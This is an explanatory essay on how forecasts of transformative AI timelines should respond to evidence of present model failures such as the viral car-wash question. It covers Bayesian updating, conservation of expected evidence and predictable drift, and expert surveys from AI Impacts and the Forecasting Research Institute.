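# How expert forecasts of AI timelines should respond to evidence of present limitations

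## Forecasts of transformative AI and the argument from present failures

Critics of forecasts that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive soon often point to a current model failing at a simple task and conclude that forecasters should move their dates later. Forecasters often answer that they already knew about such failures when they chose their dates, so one more example gives them no reason to change them.

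In early 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular example in this debate. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, although he needed to bring the car. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) repeated the experiment more carefully on seven language models, and six of them preferred walking under all six wordings of the question. Every model shifted toward driving when the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, which suggests that the stated distance had outweighed the unstated need to bring the car. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics on social media took such answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all.

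Brendan Halstead, who works with the AI Futures Project, a group that builds models of AI progress and uses them to publish dated predictions, gave a version of the forecasters' answer in August 2026. He was asking whether weak "epistemics" (roughly, an AI model's grasp of what is true and of what it actually knows) would hold back the automation of programming. He wrote that such weakness "should already be priced into the uplift trend", which tracks how much AI speeds up software engineers. Poor judgement has limited that speed-up from the start, so a forecast that extends the trend already takes it into account. Halstead acknowledged that the trend could still flatten later if judgement improves more slowly than technical skill.

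### The date and the event

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026. His median was 2038, and his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of arrival sooner and a 10% chance of arrival later. The distribution is lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive before the present but could be generations away.

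A single year is a poor summary of a curve like that. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. At the time, his curve for expert-level AI peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and left 10% for dates after 2050. Ord objects that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Because these curves are wide, "the dates should be later" is also ambiguous. A newly found weakness could halve the chance of arrival next year while barely changing the median, or it could move the whole curve a decade later.

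Forecasts also differ in what they predict. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effects on the world are very large. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but the wording differs in every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has one of the most exact definitions. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

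The forecasting site Metaculus runs separate questions on "weakly general" AI and "general" AI. In autumn 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the first and November 2030 for the second, so the stricter definition added about three years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, considers the stricter definition too demanding because it includes robotics, but also too lax because a system could meet it without being able to handle long projects or most remote jobs.

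*Automated Coder* is a narrower milestone, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A model could plausibly reach that point and still tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Such a model would have more trouble meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's bar, which covers every desk job. The same failure can therefore count heavily against one forecast and hardly at all against another, and a critic who is thinking of AGI can easily misunderstand a forecaster who is thinking only of programming.

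### Who makes the forecasts

The largest group is AI researchers who answer surveys. Katja Grace and her colleagues have polled thousands of researchers who had recently published AI papers. They understand the technology, but, as 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish excellent work on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, often about politics, and most of them know less about AI than AI experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both groups for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026, they gave similar median dates for the institute's version of AGI, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100.

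Anyone can submit predictions to Metaculus, which combines them into one forecast and scores each participant over time. The Decoder notes that this scoring gives people a motive to revise their predictions. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the dates beside the median mark the 25% and 75% points. The autumn 2026 range for general AI, March 2028 to October 2036, therefore covers only half of the probability and is narrower than an 80% range would be.

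Modellers such as the AI Futures Project choose a measure of progress, estimate how fast it is growing, and extend the curve to the level they think marks a milestone. Their dates tend to be early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They roughly define this as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI.

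Heads of AI companies also make forecasts, and newspapers report theirs most. 80,000 Hours credits them with seeing the next generation of systems before anyone else, but discounts their forecasts because they have money to raise. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of short timelines, criticizes Musk by comparing two of his predictions. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he expected superhuman ability at anything digital by the end of 2027. The criticism of Musk is fair, but it has less force against a forecaster who published a wide probability distribution in advance and said how much of it lay in later decades.

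### How evidence moves a probability

Both sides of the dispute are making claims about how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, and there is a rule for that. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those held before the evidence and the posterior odds those held after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

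Suppose a woman wonders whether the family next door has gone away for the weekend. Based on their habits, she thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. That evening she notices that their windows are dark. The windows are dark on 90% of evenings when the family is away and 30% when they are home, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

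Now suppose that the family goes to bed early, and the windows are dark eight evenings in ten even when everyone is in. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, a little over 1.1, and her probability rises only from 20% to 22%, because dark windows are now weaker evidence that the family is away. If she had already seen the windows when she settled on 20%, a friend who phones to point them out gives her no new evidence, and it would be a mistake to multiply her odds by the ratio again.

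The same reasoning applies to the car wash example. The hypothesis might be that transformative AI arrives before 2035, and the evidence that a model in 2026 recommends walking to the car wash. However silly that answer looks, it is strong evidence against the hypothesis only if it is much more likely when transformative AI is far off than when it is near. People can disagree about that in good faith, because nobody has observed how AI develops in either case.

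*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

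Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.21, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Forecasts of AI timelines are even harder to evaluate, because transformative AI arrives once or never. Nobody can score them yet, and the best available substitute is to score the same people on shorter questions and hope that their skill carries over. 80,000 Hours doubts that it does for an event this novel.

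### The critics' argument in four premises

The argument from present failures now has to account for some very large successes. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct (November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). That same month, however, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance on 59% of the questions it failed to get right. In September Marcus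 had named not making stuff up as something machines still struggle with and sober people mostly manage. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor impressive but still expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

Written out in full, with X standing for whatever the model got wrong, the case for later dates needs four premises:

1. Current systems fail at X.
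2. Transformative AI needs X.
3. Nobody will fix X soon.
4. Forecasters have not allowed for this.

Dwarkesh Patel filled in most of these with unusual care in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show, rated them five out of ten, and said the experience had "extended my timelines". His X was continual learning. A human editor gets better over six months of feedback, whereas the models he used lost what they had learned when the session ended. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current designs, and put even odds on it by 2032. Patel was revising his own forecast because of something he had not fully appreciated before, so the fourth premise was true for him, though not necessarily for everyone who read him.

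It is often easy to tell whether current systems fail at X, but a critic also has to say whether they fail on only one kind of prompt or are generally unable to do X. The size of the likelihood ratio, which determines how much a reasoning failure should change a forecast, depends on which it is. In *The Model Says Walk*, one of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving, the right answer, under every wording of the car wash question, and the other six moved toward that answer when the prompt did not show the distance.

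Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel and objected to the claim that transformative AI needs X, an ability current models lack. He shared Patel's rough date of 2032 but thought that something other than learning on the job was holding models back in most useful work. He also expected AI to fully automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning from few examples. If he is right, a system could set off the transformation without X. Forecasts that extend a trend offer a way to test whether X is necessary, because if it is, progress should fall below the trend at some point before the milestone while X is still missing.

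Kokotajlo replied to Patel that superhuman coders would speed up research, which could bring a fix sooner, and he gave even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants the critics more by supposing that AGI does require an invention as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected further wait grows with the wait so far. After *a* years without such an invention, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is *a* / (*a* + *t*). Nine years have passed, so the chance of such an invention is 50% within another nine years and 25% within three, since 9 / 12 gives a 75% chance of a longer wait.

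A handful of past inventions is a weak basis for a date, and a critic who thinks two or three separate things are missing can add up the expected wait for each and get a much later one. But these cases do show that "not for decades" does not follow from "something essential is missing". The record of earlier failures that critics cited, and how long each lasted, gives firmer evidence on this point.

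The two sides actually disagree about the remaining claim, that forecasters have not allowed for the failure. This claim is also the hardest to check from outside, because "allowing for" a failure can mean different things. A survey respondent may have thought about the failure for a minute or not at all. A modeller may never have thought about it but still have a curve that already includes its effects. Respondents' written explanations offer some evidence of how much they considered the failure. To assess the modeller's forecast, we need an account of when a forecast has counted a failure that its maker never listed.

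## When a forecast has already counted a known failure

A forecast has already *counted* a fact if the forecaster's probability takes that fact into account. Let A be the arrival of transformative AI by 2036, and let F be a known fact, such as current models' trouble with the car wash question. The forecast has counted F if the published number is P(A | F), the probability of A given F. Reminding the forecaster of F then gives her no reason to change that number.

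A forecast can account for a known failure even if the forecaster never listed it or heard of it. Her data may already include the failure's effects, as in Halstead's argument about the uplift trend, though they may not show how the same weakness will affect progress in later years.

People also say "priced in" about things they expect to happen, but then it means something weaker. If a forecaster thinks a failure will probably last another year, she has to average the probabilities she would hold if it lasted and if it didn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Once she learns which one happened, she has to move away from that average. A failure that she has fully counted today can therefore still lower her forecast next year if it persists.

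### The average of future forecasts

The averaging follows from the law of total probability. For any observation E that might or might not occur,

P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not E)

P(A) = P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)

The first line splits the ways A could happen into those with E and those without. The second rewrites each part using the definition of conditional probability. P(A | E) is what the forecaster will believe if she sees E, and P(A | not E) is what she will believe if she doesn't, so her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave the rule the name that AI forecasters use. Statisticians already knew the result. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites a 1983 work by Goldstein for it.

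Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival by 2036. Current models fail at some task, and she took that into account when she chose the 40%. She thinks the failure has a 0.3 chance of lasting another year if arrival by 2036 is coming, and a 0.6 chance if it isn't. The overall chance that it lasts is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. A year from now she will be in one of two positions:

- The failure has lasted, and her forecast is 0.12 / 0.48 = 25%.
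- Someone has fixed it, and her forecast is 0.28 / 0.52, or about 54%.

The average is 0.48 × 25% + 0.52 × 54%, which is 40% again. If a critic shows her the failure today, she can fairly answer that her forecast already accounts for it. But if the failure is still there in a year, she should lower her forecast by 15 points, to 25%.

A more optimistic forecaster, also at 40%, thinks a fix within the year is very likely either way. He gives the failure a 0.1 chance of lasting if arrival is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. If it lasts, he also falls to 25%, because the likelihood ratio is one half for both of them. But he gave that only a 16% chance, and a fix would raise him only to 43%. Yudkowsky makes the general point that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Surprise alone doesn't determine how far a forecast should move,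 since he was much more surprised than she was and they moved by the same amount.

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and it took a good life as proof too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. But a wicked life and a good life can't both raise the probability of guilt. Similarly, a critic who moves his dates later whenever a model fails at some task has to move them earlier when a model succeeds at it. A forecaster who would move her dates earlier if a known failure were fixed has to move them later, even if only slightly, each year it isn't.

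### What the forecaster knew

If the forecaster knew the exact fact and used it, she should not change her forecast. Suppose she would have said 50% if models had no such weakness, and the weakness, with a likelihood ratio of 2/3, brought her down to 40%. If a critic persuades her to apply the same ratio again, she ends up at 31% without having learned anything. This is easy to do by accident when a failure goes viral, because a thousand screenshots of the car wash question are close to a single piece of evidence. In a comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a short essay about gradual changes of belief, a reader describes hearing one person after another announce the same new conviction. Small updates on each announcement can add up to too much if the announcements all rest on the same original evidence.

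More often, the forecaster knew about the general kind of failure but not the example. Someone who made her forecast in 2025 couldn't have known about the car wash question, but could easily have known that language models stumble when an everyday question depends on something it leaves unstated. She expected more examples, so one more should change her forecast little or not at all. But she should revise it if new models fail more often than she expected, say on five such questions in ten rather than one, even though no single failure would have surprised her.

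A forecaster who knew about the failure but misjudged how long it would last needs to change her forecast as soon as she has good evidence about the duration. How far her date for the milestone should move depends on what else is delaying it. Suppose she expected a fix in 2028 and now expects one in 2032. If nothing else was in the way, her date moves by about four years. If she already thought the lack of another ability would delay the milestone until 2035, the date may not move at all.

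If the forecaster didn't know about the failure, or about anything like it, she has to count it now, but only once. Her forecast may still change only a little, because new evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The case is harder when someone knew a fact but had not seen what it implied. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravity accounted for the difference. Astronomers were already certain of the observation, so applying Bayes' rule mechanically would not make the new theory more probable, yet the observation plainly supported it. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. One common answer is that Einstein did learn something new, which was that his theory implied the old observation.

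Patel's case for later dates fits this description. It was common knowledge that language models forget between sessions, but he learned how much that matters in an actual job only by using them, and he was right to revise his forecast. "I already knew that" is therefore an incomplete defence against a critic, because a forecaster who knows about a failure may still not have considered a good argument that the milestone depends on fixing it.

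### Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at length about applying conservation of expected evidence to beliefs about AI. He focused on the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that humans can't control, but the reasoning also applies to AI timelines. He had noticed that people became much more worried each time a new model came out, even if they had expected it to be about that good.

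His main example was GPT-6, which was then still years away. If someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, their overall probability of catastrophe should already be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If they instead say 10% now because GPT-6 feels remote, then jump to 50% when it turns out to be scary smart, their first estimate left out something they already expected.

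Carlsmith found a version of this mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that if he ever faced such a system, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He realised he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

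This mistake can make timelines too long or too short. A sceptic might put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10%, but think a model will probably complete a month-long project unaided within two years and know that seeing this would raise his estimate to 50%. His estimate should already be well above 10%. Another forecaster might put the chance at 40%, but be almost certain that some failure will last through next year and know that she'll drop to 25% when it does. She should already be close to 25%.

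Carlsmith also points out that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *k* chance that their probability will later be *k* times as high. If a forecaster at 10% thought it 60% likely that she would one day be at 20%, those cases alone would contribute 12 points to the average of her future estimates, which should equal her current 10%. This limit matters most for very small probabilities. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 0.1% chance has to be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 1%.

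He notes that the rule fixes only the average change, so the direction of the next change can still be predictable. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You can be 80% confident that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%.

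The argument also assumes that the later belief will be the better one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to think so now. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more of it by then, but he calls this a judgement. He also warns against keeping a new estimate close to an old one just for consistency. If the old estimate was a bad guess, it is best to admit it and move to the right one, however large the change looks by the standards of the earlier forecast.

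That last warning matters for the claim that a forecast has already counted a failure. The forecaster in the worked example could calculate an average only because she had considered what she would think if the failure lasted and what she would think if it didn't. Many people who give a date for AGI have never asked themselves either question. Their date may still be reasonable, but it is hard to say which failures they took into account, and a persistent failure might show them that they had never thought about the matter.

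### Forecasts that keep moving in one direction

If a forecaster has already accounted for what she expects, it may seem that her forecast should be as likely to rise as to fall. Gregory Lewis's *Rational predictions often update predictably* quotes a public Facebook post in which Yudkowsky criticized others on roughly these grounds. He wrote that a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule) spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" toward views the better Bayesian reached six years earlier. The better Bayesian's own beliefs would then move like a random walk. Yudkowsky also wondered whether Metaculus would do better if it tried to predict its own forecast three years ahead.

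A forecast that has already counted a known failure is usually compared to a share price. If everyone knew a share was more likely to rise than fall tomorrow, buyers should already have pushed the price up.

Lewis replies that this confuses the average change with the most likely one. In early 2022 the Metaculus forecast gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who agreed should have expected the next news to be good for Macron, because they thought he would probably win. Lewis suggests that good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average forecast stays at 60% (2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54% = 60%). A rational forecaster could then raise the forecast several times in a row and never get the bad news.

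Questions with a deadline show the effect even more clearly. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year. Its chance of happening within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the first year passes without it, only nine years are left, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. A reader who commented on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* worked out the whole series for the equivalent case of rolling a ten-sided die once a day. The series continues with 57%, 52% and 47%, reaches 10% before the last roll, and ends at zero. None of these forecasts was a mistake. The first fall of four points was 90% likely, and it balances the 10% chance that the event happens and the forecast rises 35 points to 100%.

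Forecasts of a date drift for the same reason. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, counted at the end of the year, the expected wait is ten years. After a year without the event, the expected wait is still ten years, so the expected date has moved back by one year. At the start of that year, there was a 90% chance of this one-year slip and a 10% chance that the event would come nine years before the expected date, so the expected change in the forecast was zero.

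This helps with a complaint about forecasters with short timelines. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, accuses them of "kicking the can down the road". Its examples include *AI 2027*, whose predicted year had slipped to 2028 and then 2029, and Metaculus, whose forecast had moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. If forecasters think the yearly chance is constant, their median should slip by one year for every year of waiting. It should slip by two years under Lindy's law, and by less than one if they think the chance is rising. The Metaculus forecast moved too fast for any of these, so the forecasters were presumably reacting to something other than the passage of time.

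A single steady series of small changes is poor evidence of irrationality. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test from conservation of expected evidence. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. For a Bayesian who eventually learns the answer, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. In the ten-year example that is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The steady decline to zero totals only 0.046, but the cases where the event happens involve big jumps, which raise the average to 0.23. Augenblick and Rabin show that large swings in one person's forecast can be enough to rule out Bayesian reasoning, though a single series of tiny movements never is.

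*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) gives a different reason why good reasoners might be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Professional forecasters of interest rates have made errors that others could have predicted from their earlier errors, and economists had often taken this as a sign of irrationality or inattention. The paper simulates forecasters who follow Bayes' rule perfectly but don't know how interest rates behave in the long run. When their initial beliefs were somewhat off-centre, they made the same kinds of error for decades, because quarterly changes in rates contain little information about the long run. Unlike Lewis's forecaster, who can see her own drift coming, these forecasters couldn't foresee the pattern, which is noticeable only in hindsight. A run of revisions toward earlier AI dates could have either explanation, and under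 the second, the forecasters handled the evidence well but started from the wrong beliefs.

Yudkowsky's charge may also have been narrower than Lewis took it to be. One reader thought Yudkowsky was talking only about AI and meant that Metaculus forecasters should have expected the progress that surprised them. Lewis's mathematics doesn't address that complaint, because the complaint is about the forecasters' original expectations.

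Another reader accepted the mathematics but still defended part of the charge. This reader argued that sluggish updating is common and that a sluggish forecaster is more likely than a good one to produce a steady trend, so the trend is some evidence of sluggishness. The reader guessed a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1 for the Metaculus data but admitted making it up. With that ratio, someone who initially gave sluggishness a 50% probability would move to 67%.

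Research on how people revise forecasts gives only mixed support to the idea that they usually update too little. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament on world politics. It recalculated the scores with larger or smaller updates and found that 65% of forecasters would have done better on their final forecasts with larger ones. But making everyone's updates 20% to 30% larger would have improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%. The same forecasts also moved too much on average. Augenblick and Rabin found the same problem when they applied their test to tournament forecasts from the same period, which moved 20% more than they should have for the amount of uncertainty they resolved.

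People can overreact to weak evidence and also underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in an experiment with 500 people. Each participant saw a signal of known reliability about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted about correctly to a signal that was right 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 1.8). They reacted too little to stronger signals and too much to weaker ones, treating the very weakest as if they were twice as strong. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was still far away.

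AI timeline questions are usually years from being settled, and most news about them is weak evidence. On this evidence, forecasters seem at least as likely to overreact to each new failure or success as to update too slowly. A steady trend in one forecaster's dates should therefore count only slightly against them. Lewis recommends a better check, which is to measure their calibration over many questions. If a forecaster's first answers are well calibrated and later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly.

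Lewis also warns against treating people as better forecasters because the consensus later moved toward them. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, someone else gives 99% to each, and nine of them happen. On those nine, the crowd moves toward the bolder forecaster, who seems to have been ahead of it every time. But the penalty for the tenth is so large that the bolder forecaster has the worse average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.090.

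### Checking a claim that something is priced in

Anyone can claim afterwards to have expected a failure, so the most direct check is whether the forecaster wrote about it beforehand. A dated rationale that mentions the failure, or the kind of failure, is good evidence that the forecaster knew about it. A rationale that also gives the size of the effect is better, for example one stating that the forecast would have been 50% without this weakness and is 40% with it. A forecaster could write that models "still make silly mistakes" without having adjusted the forecast at all. Someone who forecasts by fitting a curve can instead show which data went into it and whether the AI models behind those data had the weakness.

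It also helps to ask when the forecaster expects the failure to end. Kokotajlo gives even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, and Patel gives even odds by 2032. If models still can't learn on the job when 2029 begins, Kokotajlo can't say he had already counted this failure, because he gave that outcome only half of his probability. If a forecaster can't give even a rough date, it is hard to see how she could have averaged over the cases where the failure lasts and where it ends.

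A prediction has to be clear enough that people can agree on whether it came true. The essay on the "AI bubble" says that in March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months, and that nothing close to this happened. Amodei maintained that it was true within Anthropic and some other companies, and when questioned he narrowed the claim to many teams there. Even if he was right about those teams, the prediction was wrong if it was about code in general.

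The forecaster should be able to name a result that would change her forecast. By conservation of expected evidence, if a result would move her dates earlier, its absence has to move them later by some amount, so it is worth asking her about both. One reader of *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* said they had treated mathematics as a sort of tripwire. The language model Minerva's skill at it was one of the results that moved their median from about 2050 to the early 2030s. In cases like this, where someone has named a specific obstacle and it disappears, the essay argues that they should update all the way at once rather than a little at a time.

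Critics can use the same checks on themselves. One who thought *AI 2027* was very inaccurate published *My AI Predictions for 2027* because being right wouldn't count without a public record. One prediction is that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. If AI is doing so by then, the critic will have a specific reason to move to earlier dates, and everyone else will be able to see whether they do.

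## What expert surveys reveal about the limitations forecasters have counted

Surveys are the largest record of what forecasters thought before any particular AI failure became widely known. Since 2016, thousands of AI researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive, and a few hundred experts on a newer panel have also written down their reasons.

### The main surveys and their dates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the two later rounds, which went to people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. The 2023 round had 2,778, partly because the team invited authors from six venues instead of two.

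The surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others for when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Either way, they had to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. The combined forecasts reached 50% in these years:

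| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 answers are now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. The journal version of the survey paper, published that October, still had no results from after 2023.

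The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It surveys the same people about once a month, so it can track how they change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes per question, and the average explanation was 92 words.

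In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, respondents forecast AGI under the strict definition that covers every desk job. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date of 2050, 25% point of 2039 and 75% point of 2065 all assume that this happens. Multiplying by 0.8 removes that assumption and gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts therefore reach even odds in the late 2050s, several years after the date that people usually quote. Superforecasters also gave 80%, so their median of 2047 means about a 40% chance by then. These figures are rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

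The institute's announcement defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but in a footnote it has to outperform "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. Anyone who had the footnote's definition in mind would probably give a later date.

### How the wording changes the date

In all three surveys, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every job were at least 69 years apart. This is surprising because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much. One possible reason is that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

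Another possible explanation for the later occupation dates is that the occupation question came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. This exercise encourages people to look for obstacles. If that pushed the dates back, the people who answered the task question hadn't considered those obstacles, and a critic who pointed one out would be telling them something new. But the occupation dates could also be less accurate, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give it too much weight.

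The format of the answer also matters. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each. Someone with a definite curve in mind would give consistent answers in either format. But in 2023, the 50% point for AI doing every task was 17 years away (about 2040) for people who named years and 34 years away (about 2057) for people who gave probabilities. This gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts still moved earlier, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

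Experts' forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task don't seem to come from a list of what it still can't do. The surveys also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks in the original survey moved later, while the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 14 years earlier. Forecasters working from such a list would be unlikely to make both changes.

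They may have been extending a trend instead. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own areas had covered since they started working in them. At the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task, and far from the 93 years they gave for every occupation. If the researchers relied on a sense of past progress, they may have counted known failures in the way Halstead describes without having to think about them.

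Even the published curves depend partly on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a continuous distribution to each respondent's three points and then decide how to combine the results. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which are lopsided curves with a long tail of late dates, and averaged them.

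### The limitations that experts named

LEAP's eighth wave asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but a question from the second wave is more useful for judging particular failures. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists to list the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, and it turned the most common answers into a list of seven. For the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts then predicted in August and September 2025 what share of the expert panel would call each one a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030.

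| Limitation | Median prediction | Middle half of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment (robotics) | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalising to new situations | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

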